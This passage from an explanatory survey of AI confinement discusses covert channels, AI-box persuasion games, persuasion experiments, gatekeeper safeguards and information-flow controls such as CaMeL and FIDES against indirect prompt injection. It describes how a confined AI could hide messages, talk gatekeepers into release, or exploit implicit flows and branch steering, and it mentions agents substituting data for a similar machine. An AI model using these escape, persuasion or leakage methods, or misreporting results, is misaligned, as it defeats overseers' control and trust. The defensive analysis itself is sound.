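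Schroeder de Witt thinks that AI systems with learned behaviour will generally meet these assumptions. Nobody can completely specify such a system, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channels. Training can settle on any of many equally good conventions for working together, and an outsider who cannot repeat the training can't predict which. Training goals that reliably exclude harmful behaviour are also hard to design. Cryptographers have found ways to hide messages in ordinary-looking output so that, under certain conditions, a monitor with realistic computing power cannot detect them. If he is right, removing every channel is impractical, and narrowing the remaining ones does not necessarily reduce the harm.

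He identifies three conditions, at least one of which must hold before a limit on leakage also limits harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the amount of information needed on average to convey it.

A program with a malicious author should also count as a strategic sender. Schroeder de Witt is right that an ordinary program has no preference about what it leaks, but its author may have one. In Lampson's example, the owner arranged for the bill to reveal that a customer was insolvent, a very damaging fact that takes only one bit to convey. A reasoning system differs in that nobody has to plan the leak in advance.

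Schroeder de Witt also concedes that researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, already measure leaks by their value to an adversary and not just in bits. In their models, the analyst decides beforehand what each piece of information is worth. He is concerned with agents that work out that value themselves, perhaps using shared knowledge that the analyst does not have.

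### Many records and one diagnosis

How much harm a small leak can do depends on how the harm is spread through the data. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records of 1,000 bits each, and a confined system can leak at most 1,000 bits. If the harm comes from exposing large numbers of patients, the limit works well, because the system can leak only about one record. Even if it chooses the worst record, and that record is 100 times as damaging as the average, the leak does about 0.1 per cent of the harm that leaking every record would do. Model weights are an even clearer case, because a thief with a thousandth of them doesn't have a working model.

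Now suppose that one of the patients is a politician. Her opponents think there is a 50 per cent chance that she has a particular illness, and they want to find out whether she does. The answer is only one bit of information, so the limit of 1,000 bits doesn't protect her, and neither would a limit of 10 bits.

Even a capacity of half a bit, which is less than the entropy of the fact, can be harmful. A single use of the channel with 11 per cent noise carries half a bit, and it would give her opponents the right answer 89 per cent of the time. They could do nearly as much damage as if they were certain. Schroeder de Witt's first statement of the capacity condition therefore rules out certainty but not a strong suspicion. He puts it better elsewhere in the note, where he says that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

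Even a faint channel fails this test if the system can use it often enough. With noise of 49 per cent, her opponents learn almost nothing from one signal. But if the system sends the same answer 10,000 times and her opponents take the majority answer, they will be right about 98 per cent of the time. At 1,000 uses a second, this takes ten seconds. A useful limit therefore has to cover the total amount the system sends while the fact is still worth knowing, not only the rate.

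The one-bit leak depends on the receiver already knowing what to ask. If her opponents had no particular illness in mind and there were 1,024 equally likely possibilities, the system would need 10 bits to identify the right one. Describing a fact that nobody had thought of would take even more. So the argument is strongest for facts that outsiders already suspect, although most practical limits would still let a few dozen bits through.

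### How much of the argument holds in practice

Strategic confinement also depends on whether someone at the other end can interpret the signal. For a language model, an obvious candidate is another copy of the same model, which has learned the same conventions. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games, and others that found early signs of models hiding simple messages in text. These studies make his premises plausible, but some of them are preliminary, and he reports no experiment of his own. He notes that whether separate agents can settle on compatible schemes seems to depend on things like shared files and repeated contact, which operators can restrict.

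The results on undetectable messages also apply mainly to a monitor that only watches. None of the schemes Schroeder de Witt reviews has a general guarantee against a monitor that alters the messages. Operators could have another program rewrite every reply in different words. This would destroy a message hidden in the choice of synonyms, but not one hidden in the meaning, and he cites work that found simple rewriting significantly reduced usefulness. Rewriting also can't remove a message carried by a yes-or-no answer, because there is no wording to change.

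More capable AI might also help defenders as much as it helps the systems they confine. Schroeder de Witt replies that better tools mostly improve monitoring and help narrow channels, while the confined systems get better at turning whatever capacity is left into harm. But this seems to underrate another use for better tools, which is to work out which facts in a collection would be most damaging so that defenders can protect those separately.

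Some monitoring may become less useful, however. Investigators sometimes test for a secret channel by posing as the other party to it, which they can no longer do convincingly if agents can authenticate their messages.

Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that whatever they communicate secretly cannot cause unacceptable harm. He suggests working on agents' incentives and common knowledge, but admits that it is far from clear what tools could control common knowledge.

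For some secrets, a simpler way to follow his recommendation is to change the secret before all of it can leak. If the operators replace a 256-bit key every minute, a channel of 1 bit per second can leak at most 60 bits of each key before it is replaced, and the remaining 196 bits are far too many to guess. Limiting the channel's capacity then does limit the harm, provided that old keys also stop opening old files. Otherwise, the rest of an old key can leak later and still be useful.

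A diagnosis doesn't expire, and nobody can replace it with a new one, but operators can keep it from systems that don't need it. A program that schedules hospital appointments needs to know how long each appointment will take and which room it needs, but not what is wrong with the patient. Operators should also check what the program could infer, since a weekly booking in the cancer ward reveals nearly as much as the diagnosis. This protection isn't available for a system that helps doctors choose treatments, because that system needs the diagnosis.

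## Can the people who read the answers be protected from them?

A system that helps doctors choose treatments needs the diagnosis, and somebody has to read its advice. If that reader can also loosen the system's restrictions, they are a gatekeeper, and the authorised channel to them is a possible way out. Even without a fault in the software to exploit, the system can persuade the gatekeeper that loosening the restrictions is right, mislead them about what they are approving, offer them something in return, or keep arguing until they give in.

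*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, gives several reasons why a machine might be more persuasive than a dedicated human. It can draft many replies and send the one that seems most persuasive. It has no reputation to protect. It can play a role, such as a doctor, and people may then credit it with a doctor's qualities. It also does not tire, so it can continue a conversation for as long as the other person is willing.

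### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who proposed to seal an AI off except for one text channel and release it only when they were convinced it was safe. They said they could not imagine anything it could say that would make them release it against their will. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the person playing the gatekeeper $10 if he wasn't released. Nathan Russell, who played in March, and David McFadzean, who played in July for $20, both let him out.

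After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future ones. The player acting as the AI may lie and manipulate but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it deliberately and voluntarily, so it does not win if the gatekeeper types the words of release by mistake or accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

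Neither player in the AI-box experiment may reveal what happened unless both agree. In a message to a mailing list, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that people who read the conversation would say it wouldn't have convinced them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

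A player known as Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013, then won later that year against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had never lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes how Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality beforehand and prepared 30 to 40 lines of attack. New rules for this game required gatekeepers to read and answer each message and do nothing else at the same time. Tuxedage then lost two games for much higher stakes and later won another. The final record of three wins and three losses appears to include a game won as the gatekeeper, which leaves two wins in five games as the AI.

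Other players have reported wins. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) published the conversation with the consent of the gatekeeper, who had put the chance of losing at zero. Part of the log was missing, and the players reconstructed it from memory. Much as Yudkowsky had predicted, one reader said he would never have done what this gatekeeper did, though he thought somebody would. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

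### What a few secret games can show

Yudkowsky said the games were meant to show that people can be persuaded even when they can't imagine how. The games support this fairly well. Several gatekeepers were sure they would win but lost. Even Alexei, who beat Tuxedage, concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument was a terrible way to estimate his chance of being persuaded.

These games give little evidence of how often a gatekeeper would fail, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He and Tuxedage together won five of their ten games as the AI. Those ten were not a random sample, because both players chose their opponents and gatekeepers volunteered because the game interested them. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that the AI had lost most of the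 many games played. A commenter on Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others had done the same.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how the AI won. A gatekeeper might have given in to a good argument, or might have wanted to help publicise the dangers of AI. Tuxedage had other players read the logs of some games and confirm that nobody had broken the rules, which makes cheating less likely but doesn't reveal the gatekeepers' motives.

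These gatekeepers also didn't believe they were releasing anything dangerous. They stood to lose some money and pride, and the money may have mattered. In the games by Yudkowsky and Tuxedage with known stakes, the AI won all three with $40 or less at stake but only one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the high-stakes gatekeepers about one time in 14, and the opponents differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that gatekeepers resist harder when more is at stake.

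Other differences favour a real AI. The human players had only a few hours, could not offer real bribes, and could not win by trickery. A real system might be far more capable and might talk to its gatekeeper every working day.

### Persuasion by current systems

Larger experiments have measured how persuasive AI systems are, though on much easier tasks than persuading someone to release them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

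The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

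| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | Further advantage of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

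The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

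Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

### From strangers to trained staff

A gatekeeper should be harder to persuade than these participants, because a gatekeeper who breaks the rules may lose a job or cause a disaster. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received. Agreement can also rise by 13 points without leading to action, since somebody whose agreement with release rises from 2 to 15 out of 100 will still refuse.

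The participants also had no reason to expect manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but knowing that a machine wrote a message is much weaker protection than knowing that the machine may be trying to escape. Their coaching taught people to persuade, so it doesn't show whether training could help people resist persuasion. Knowledge of the subject helped only slightly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

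A commenter on Datawitch's account pointed out that prisoners constantly try to talk their way past guards and almost never succeed. This is a better comparison than the donations, because guards have training, colleagues and a lot to lose. But prisoners are not generally more capable than guards, and a prison can tolerate an occasional escape.

Even a very resistant gatekeeper may fail eventually. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per working day, independently of other days. Over 250 days, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. The system may also ask for much less than its freedom. A request to add one site to the allowlist, with a good technical reason, looks like the requests staff approve every day. The measured results seem more relevant to decisions like this, where the gatekeeper has no strong view and the system supplies most of the information.

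### Less text and less time

The most direct protection is to ban free text, since short answers from a fixed list leave little room for an argument. Replacing text with pictures is not a safe compromise because, as *The AGI Containment Problem* points out, an image can contain a hidden message or data that exploits a flaw in the software that displays it.

Operators who need explanations can limit their length. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the restricted AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one. That reduced its effect by only about 30 per cent, so it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. (The restriction also slowed the replies, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of speed.)

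Operators can also limit how long a gatekeeper talks to the system. Tuxedage believed that the game against Alexei would have ended differently if he had not had to leave when the time was up, and Datawitch gave in well after the required two hours. If each session has a fixed end, a tired gatekeeper doesn't have to decide when to leave. But the conversations in the first three experiments lasted a median of only 14 minutes, so a time limit protects against exhaustion more than against persuasion. It also requires more gatekeepers for the same work, which makes it more likely that at least one is easy to persuade.

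Another option is to wait before loosening any restrictions and keep the gatekeeper away from the system in the meantime. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. SoundLogic also said, after some thought, that he no longer stood by his decision to release the AI. But five months is too long to wait to approve a software update, and these results don't show how much persuasion wears off in a day or a week. The system can also argue against the delay. In Tuxedage's example, an AI argues that 150,000 people die for every day the gatekeeper refuses to let it out. Waiting also does little for someone who has believed a lie, unless they use the time to check it.

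### Separating readers from decisions

Gatekeepers are vulnerable because they both read the output and control the restrictions. Operators can give these jobs to different people. A reader who can't release the system has less to offer it in a bargain, and flattery or pressure may have much less effect on the person who decides if it arrives secondhand.

But people without the authority to release an AI may still be physically able to do it. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone. He suggested a version of his game in which the gatekeeper could release the AI but had no right to, and left it to others to try. The person who decides will also usually rely on the readers' reports. If the readers have come to believe something false, they will report it sincerely, and the person who decides may trust a colleague more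 than a machine.

Operators can also require several people to agree. Suppose the system has a 5 per cent chance of persuading any one of three gatekeepers. If they decide independently, it has a 0.7 per cent chance of persuading a majority and about a 0.01 per cent chance of persuading all three. If one argument would work on all of them or on none, the chance stays at 5 per cent whether the operators require a majority or all three to agree. The real chance probably lies in between, because colleagues in one laboratory share training and assumptions, and a gatekeeper who has been persuaded may persuade the others.

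The risk depends on whether the rules require several people to agree before releasing the system or let any one of them release it. If ten people can each release it alone, and each has the same 5 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Yudkowsky also suggested testing committees, including one whose members the AI could contact secretly, one at a time. Operators can prevent these conversations by showing every member the same log.

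### Programs between the system and its readers

Yampolskiy wanted to limit human contact with the AI as far as possible. In his protocol, unintelligent programs would handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI, and they would have no option to release it. This avoids relying on human supervisors, who might accept a bribe, pity the system or grow tired.

A program that filters an AI system's answers can have faults, and a capable system may find them. A very simple filter, which passes on only "yes" or "no", is short enough for people to check line by line, but it limits how useful the answers can be. A filter that judges whether a paragraph is manipulative can let through more useful answers, but it is much more complicated and therefore harder to trust. If it uses a language model, the system may be able to influence that model with text.

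Even a filter that works perfectly passes on a false "yes", and somebody will act on it. People also maintain the filter, and even if the program has no option to release the AI, it offers little protection if one of those people can be persuaded to replace it.

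## Can rules for classified information govern what AI agents pass on?

A filter can decide whether to pass on a message by checking only where the information came from and who may receive it, without judging its content. Governments developed rules of this kind, known as multi-level security, for computers that held material at several levels of secrecy. Researchers have recently adapted them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email program or a web browser.

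### No reading up, no writing down

The best-known rules date from 1973, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote them for the US military. Each file has a label, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and each user has a clearance. A program may not read files above its user's level or write to files below it.

The second rule protects against the program as well as the user. Suppose a spy has tampered with a general's text editor. The editor can open top-secret files, but it can't copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. This protection works without anyone checking the editor for tampering. But the rule also restricts programs that haven't been tampered with, so the general can't write even a harmless unclassified note in the same session.

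In 1977, Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect trustworthiness instead of secrecy. In his model, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. A payroll program, for example, may not read salaries from an anonymous web page. A system that protects both secrecy and trustworthiness needs a separate label for each, because the two vary independently. An informer's rumour, for instance, may be secret but unreliable.

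### What label does a mixture get?

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how labels should combine. Data derived from several sources takes the lowest label that is at least as strict as the label of each source. Mathematicians call this the join, written A ⊕ B. If A → C means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled C, then

A ⊕ B → C exactly when A → C and B → C.

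One check on the mixture therefore does the work of checking every ingredient.

Secret and confidential data combine to give secret data. In another of Denning's examples, the labels are medical, financial and criminal. A report that draws on medical and financial records carries both labels, and may go only where both kinds of record may go. Neither label is stricter than the other, but a single scale of communication levels would have to rank them. A lattice is an ordered set of labels that can leave some pairs unranked, as long as every pair has a join and a greatest lower bound. The join is the least restrictive label that covers both.

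Labels also apply to each item and each user, whereas communication levels apply to everything a confined system receives or sends. With labels, the same program may send a timetable to anyone but a diagnosis only to the patient's doctor. Denning saw this as a more flexible form of confinement. The usual way to stop a service from leaking a customer's data was to make it keep no data after each job, but labels would let it keep whatever was not confidential.

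### Why a language model raises every label

Classification labels tend to become more restrictive. In some early systems, a file took on the label of the most secret file that was open at the same time. If someone writing a secret report looked up a word in a public dictionary, the dictionary became secret, and people with lower clearances could no longer use it.

Engineers can often avoid this in ordinary software, because they can trace which inputs affect an output. The total of one spreadsheet column, for example, doesn't depend on the next column. In a language model, everything in the context (the text the model has in front of it) can affect every word of the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each response the join of the labels of everything in the conversation. After an agent has read one secret document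 and one untrusted web page, everything it writes is labeled secret and untrusted, even a reply that has nothing to do with either.

Checking whether the reply repeats words from the secret document would not solve this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that harm can come from a text's influence as well as its content. For example, an untrusted page may lead an agent to delete a file even if the command contains none of the page's words.

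Costa and colleagues describe a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and others, that finds which messages actually influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. The new response can then carry a less restrictive label. But methods that run the model several times slow agents down substantially, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

### One email, one web page and one message

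Suppose Maria asks her agent to read an email from her colleague Tom about moving their office, look at a removal firm's web page, and then send a message. Tom sent the email to Maria and Priya. The company trusts authenticated email from its staff but not web pages.

The agent keeps two labels. The first lists who may read its output. When the agent combines sources, the list includes only people who may read all of them. The second label records whether the output is trusted, and a single untrusted source makes the output untrusted. A strict policy lets the agent send a message only if the recipient is on the list and the agent's context is trusted.

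| What the agent has read | Who may read its output | Trusted? | Message to Tom | Message to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's request | Anyone | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| The request and Tom's email | Maria, Tom, Priya | Yes | Allowed | Blocked |
| The request, the email and the web page | Maria, Tom, Priya | No | Blocked | Blocked |

After reading both sources, the agent can't even ask whether the firm is free on 14 March. The message may reveal nothing that Tom would mind, but its label depends on where it came from, so Maria has to review and approve it.

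When she approves the message, she makes two decisions. She releases information to someone who was not on the list, which security engineers call declassification, and she accepts an action that an untrusted web page may have influenced. She can make the first decision by reading the message. For the second, she also needs to know, for instance, whether the agent took the firm's address from her own contacts or from the web page.

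*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy that requires only one of the two conditions to hold. Tom may receive the message even after the agent has read the web page, because he is allowed to read the private material. The firm may receive a message based on the email alone, because nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Maria has to approve a message only if it goes to the firm and the agent has already read the web page.

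### Keeping the planner away from hostile text

The trust label matters because attackers can hide instructions in documents, emails and web pages that an agent will read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The removal firm's page might contain a hidden instruction for any agent to forward its user's inbox to a stranger. The agent receives this text along with its user's request and may obey the instruction.

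Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or filter them out, but neither method is guaranteed to work. Kolluri and colleagues cite Nasr and others, who bypassed a combination of two such defences every time and found a dozen other defences about as easy to bypass.

A policy on labels can give a guarantee, but it may leave an agent able to do very little once the agent has read anything untrusted. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two language models. A privileged model decides what to do and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

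Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If Maria asks it to summarise Tom's email and send the summary to Priya, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model sees Maria's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the result.
2. An interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) fetches the email and stores it in a variable, which the privileged model can name but not open.
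3. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, which goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before every use of a tool, it checks these facts against the security policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

A hostile instruction in the email could spoil the summary, but it can't add a line to the program. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only if the email mentions a deadline, the email can determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), and note that the attacker can choose only among branches the privileged model has already written.

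The privileged model has to plan in advance for everything the task might require. That is difficult for a request like "do what is on my to-do list", because the list determines the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same design to agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen. The planner has to write the whole plan, including loops and branches, before the agent observes anything.

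FIDES, the system in the paper by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time instead. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts whose labels would raise the label of the conversation. The planner receives the rest of the result and the names of the variables that hold the hidden parts. It can pass a variable to another tool unopened, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label and the policy may block later actions.

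The answer from the quarantined model can be limited to yes or no. For example, the planner might ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could get a false meeting into the calendar, but has only one bit with which to influence the planner. The policy may accept such an answer as a basis for action, for the same reason that short answers limit what an oracle can do. (The main experiment did not include this feature.)

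### Results and cost on AgentDojo

Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and workplace messaging account (Slack). Testers can hide an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent reads.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues report that systems like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. Costa and colleagues' results with OpenAI's GPT-4o show an even larger loss. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

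| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policy checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of the loss. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with checks.

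Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either with the checks. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the data mostly makes them less disruptive.

The figure of zero excludes three attacks on FIDES with checks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. The researchers removed them after inspecting the results by hand. Across all the planners, the attacks they discounted included attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of a result. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work, but a real operator doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will write.

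Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy cannot distinguish an instruction to pay a genuine bill from a thief's instruction. In another task, the agent has to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. It should have been blocked after reading the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, but it used only the trusted amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious, and changed the password without breaking any rule.

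### How many approvals does a person have to give?

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons make the protected systems look worse than they are. Many products already ask the user to approve any action with serious consequences. The earlier tests scored protected agents as if nobody could approve anything, but scored ordinary agents as if a person had approved everything. When the researchers counted only the tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent using the model o3-mini completed 24.3 per cent and FIDES 50.1 per cent.

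Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without approval. It runs on top of FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals over the benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 per cent against 75.7.

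PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trusted, and the agent can then do all ten without separate approvals.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers instead assumed that users would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones, even though this is the hardest part of a gatekeeper's job. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests lead people to click without reading, and that an attacker may manipulate what a request displays.

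Endorsement reduces the number of requests but makes each one more important. If the email contains an eleventh job written by an attacker, a user who carelessly endorses the email authorises that job along with the rest. With separate approvals, the user would see the strange request on its own, though perhaps only after approving ten ordinary ones by habit. PRUDENTIA doesn't offer a similar blanket release for secret data, because the researchers thought that whether to release private information depends too much on the recipient and occasion.

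### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one giving instructions to the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a group can fail even if CaMeL protects every member.

In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent receives the records in a variable without reading them, but it puts the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats these instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's text and adds an email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent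 to another.

They also prove that in any group of two or more such agents with access to an untrusted source, some request will make one agent's instructions depend on untrusted data, as long as the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they find.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate ways to communicate. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries variables, which the planner can't open. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This applies Biba's rule to the boundary between agents.

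The researchers adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent, or about nine attacks across the five models, succeeded with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Without protection, success rates varied widely between models, with 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks that adapt to GPT-5.5 might still succeed.

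On a different benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to be better at writing a plan in advance, so the losses may continue to shrink. But the researchers turned off all policies about who may receive data, to test only whether attackers could change the plan, so the figures exclude any loss those policies would have caused.

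### Who writes the rules, and who has to be trusted?

The guarantee depends on someone labeling the data correctly and writing a sound policy for each tool. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but admit that people may have shared it more widely, so the label can be too strict. A label that is too permissive is more serious. If an operator labels a shared folder as trusted and outsiders can write to it, an attacker can put instructions there and the planner will read them.

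Policies can also miss harm that develops over several steps. For example, five payments might each be below a limit even though their total is far above it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what may happen before or after something else.

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the user, the tools and the planner are trustworthy and that the attacker is an outsider who can write to only some of the data. In the confinement problem, by contrast, the program itself is untrusted. Bell and LaPadula's rules work even if the program is hostile, but some of the newer policies do not.

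The difference matters most for the looser policy in Maria's example. That policy lets the agent send the contents of Tom's email to the removal firm, on the grounds that nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This reasoning fails if the model itself tries to leak the email, because the trust label covers the text in the context but not the model's aims. Operators who distrust the model should check the recipient every time, whatever the trust label, though they will then have to approve more messages.

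CaMeL limits what a hostile planner can do, because the planner writes its program without seeing the private data. But the program's actions can still depend on that data. The program might check a medical record that the planner can't see, then book one meeting room if the patient has cancer and another if not. Anyone who can see the bookings then learns the diagnosis, although no message contains it.

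### Leaks that labels miss

Denning called this kind of leak an implicit flow. The simple rules on reading and writing prevent it because they bar any program allowed to read the record from writing anything to the public calendar. Systems that track each value separately are less restrictive, but they can miss such leaks.

She discussed an example by J. S. Fenton, in which a is a secret that is either true or false. The program sets b and c to false and gives both a public label. If a is false, it sets c to true. Then, if c is false, it sets b to true. At the end, b always equals a, but a tracker that updates labels only when the program changes a value still labels b public. If a is true, the program never changes c, so c is still public when b gets its label from c. If a is false, the program never changes b, so b keeps its original public label.

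Peters-Gill and colleagues report a version of this fault in CaMeL, whose interpreter can miss what a value reveals when the program skips a branch. They say multi-CaMeL inherits the weakness. They cite *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in the style of CaMeL and gives a computer-checked proof of noninterference, the property that secret inputs change nothing an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues chose to allow implicit flows in FIDES, arguing that preventing them would amount to banning every publicly visible action after an agent has read anything secret.

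Denning also warned that a program could leak a secret by deliberately breaking the rules a number of times that depended on the secret. Someone could then work out the secret from the record of blocked operations. Fifty years later, critics found a similar leak in CaMeL, which retries when a plan fails, because whether a plan fails can depend on private data. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying.

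None of these systems controls covert channels such as the time an action takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests future work on constant-time execution, which would make the running time independent of secret data.

### Correct labels on false text

A label records where text came from, not whether it is true. Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise three emails about a project for her manager, and one contains a hidden instruction to leave out all the problems. The quarantined model may follow it. The summary still has the correct label, the manager is on the list of readers, and Maria chose the recipient herself, so a policy that checks only the plan and the recipient allows the agent to send it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and say a stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but then the agent would need approval to summarise email from outsiders.

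False results can also arise without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw an agent return data for a similar machine or similar dates when it could not find the data requested. The coordinating agent had written its program before the reply arrived, and sometimes carried on as if the data were correct.

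## Can confinement be proved secure, or proved impossible?

Proofs about CaMeL and similar systems assume that the interpreter and the underlying computer work correctly. Among researchers seeking more general results, one group argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible because of limits on what any program can compute, and another has proved that a working operating-system kernel keeps the programs it runs apart. Both can be correct, because the impossibility argument is about predicting what an arbitrary program will do, while the kernel proof is about what one kernel allows.

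### A program that does harm only if another program stops

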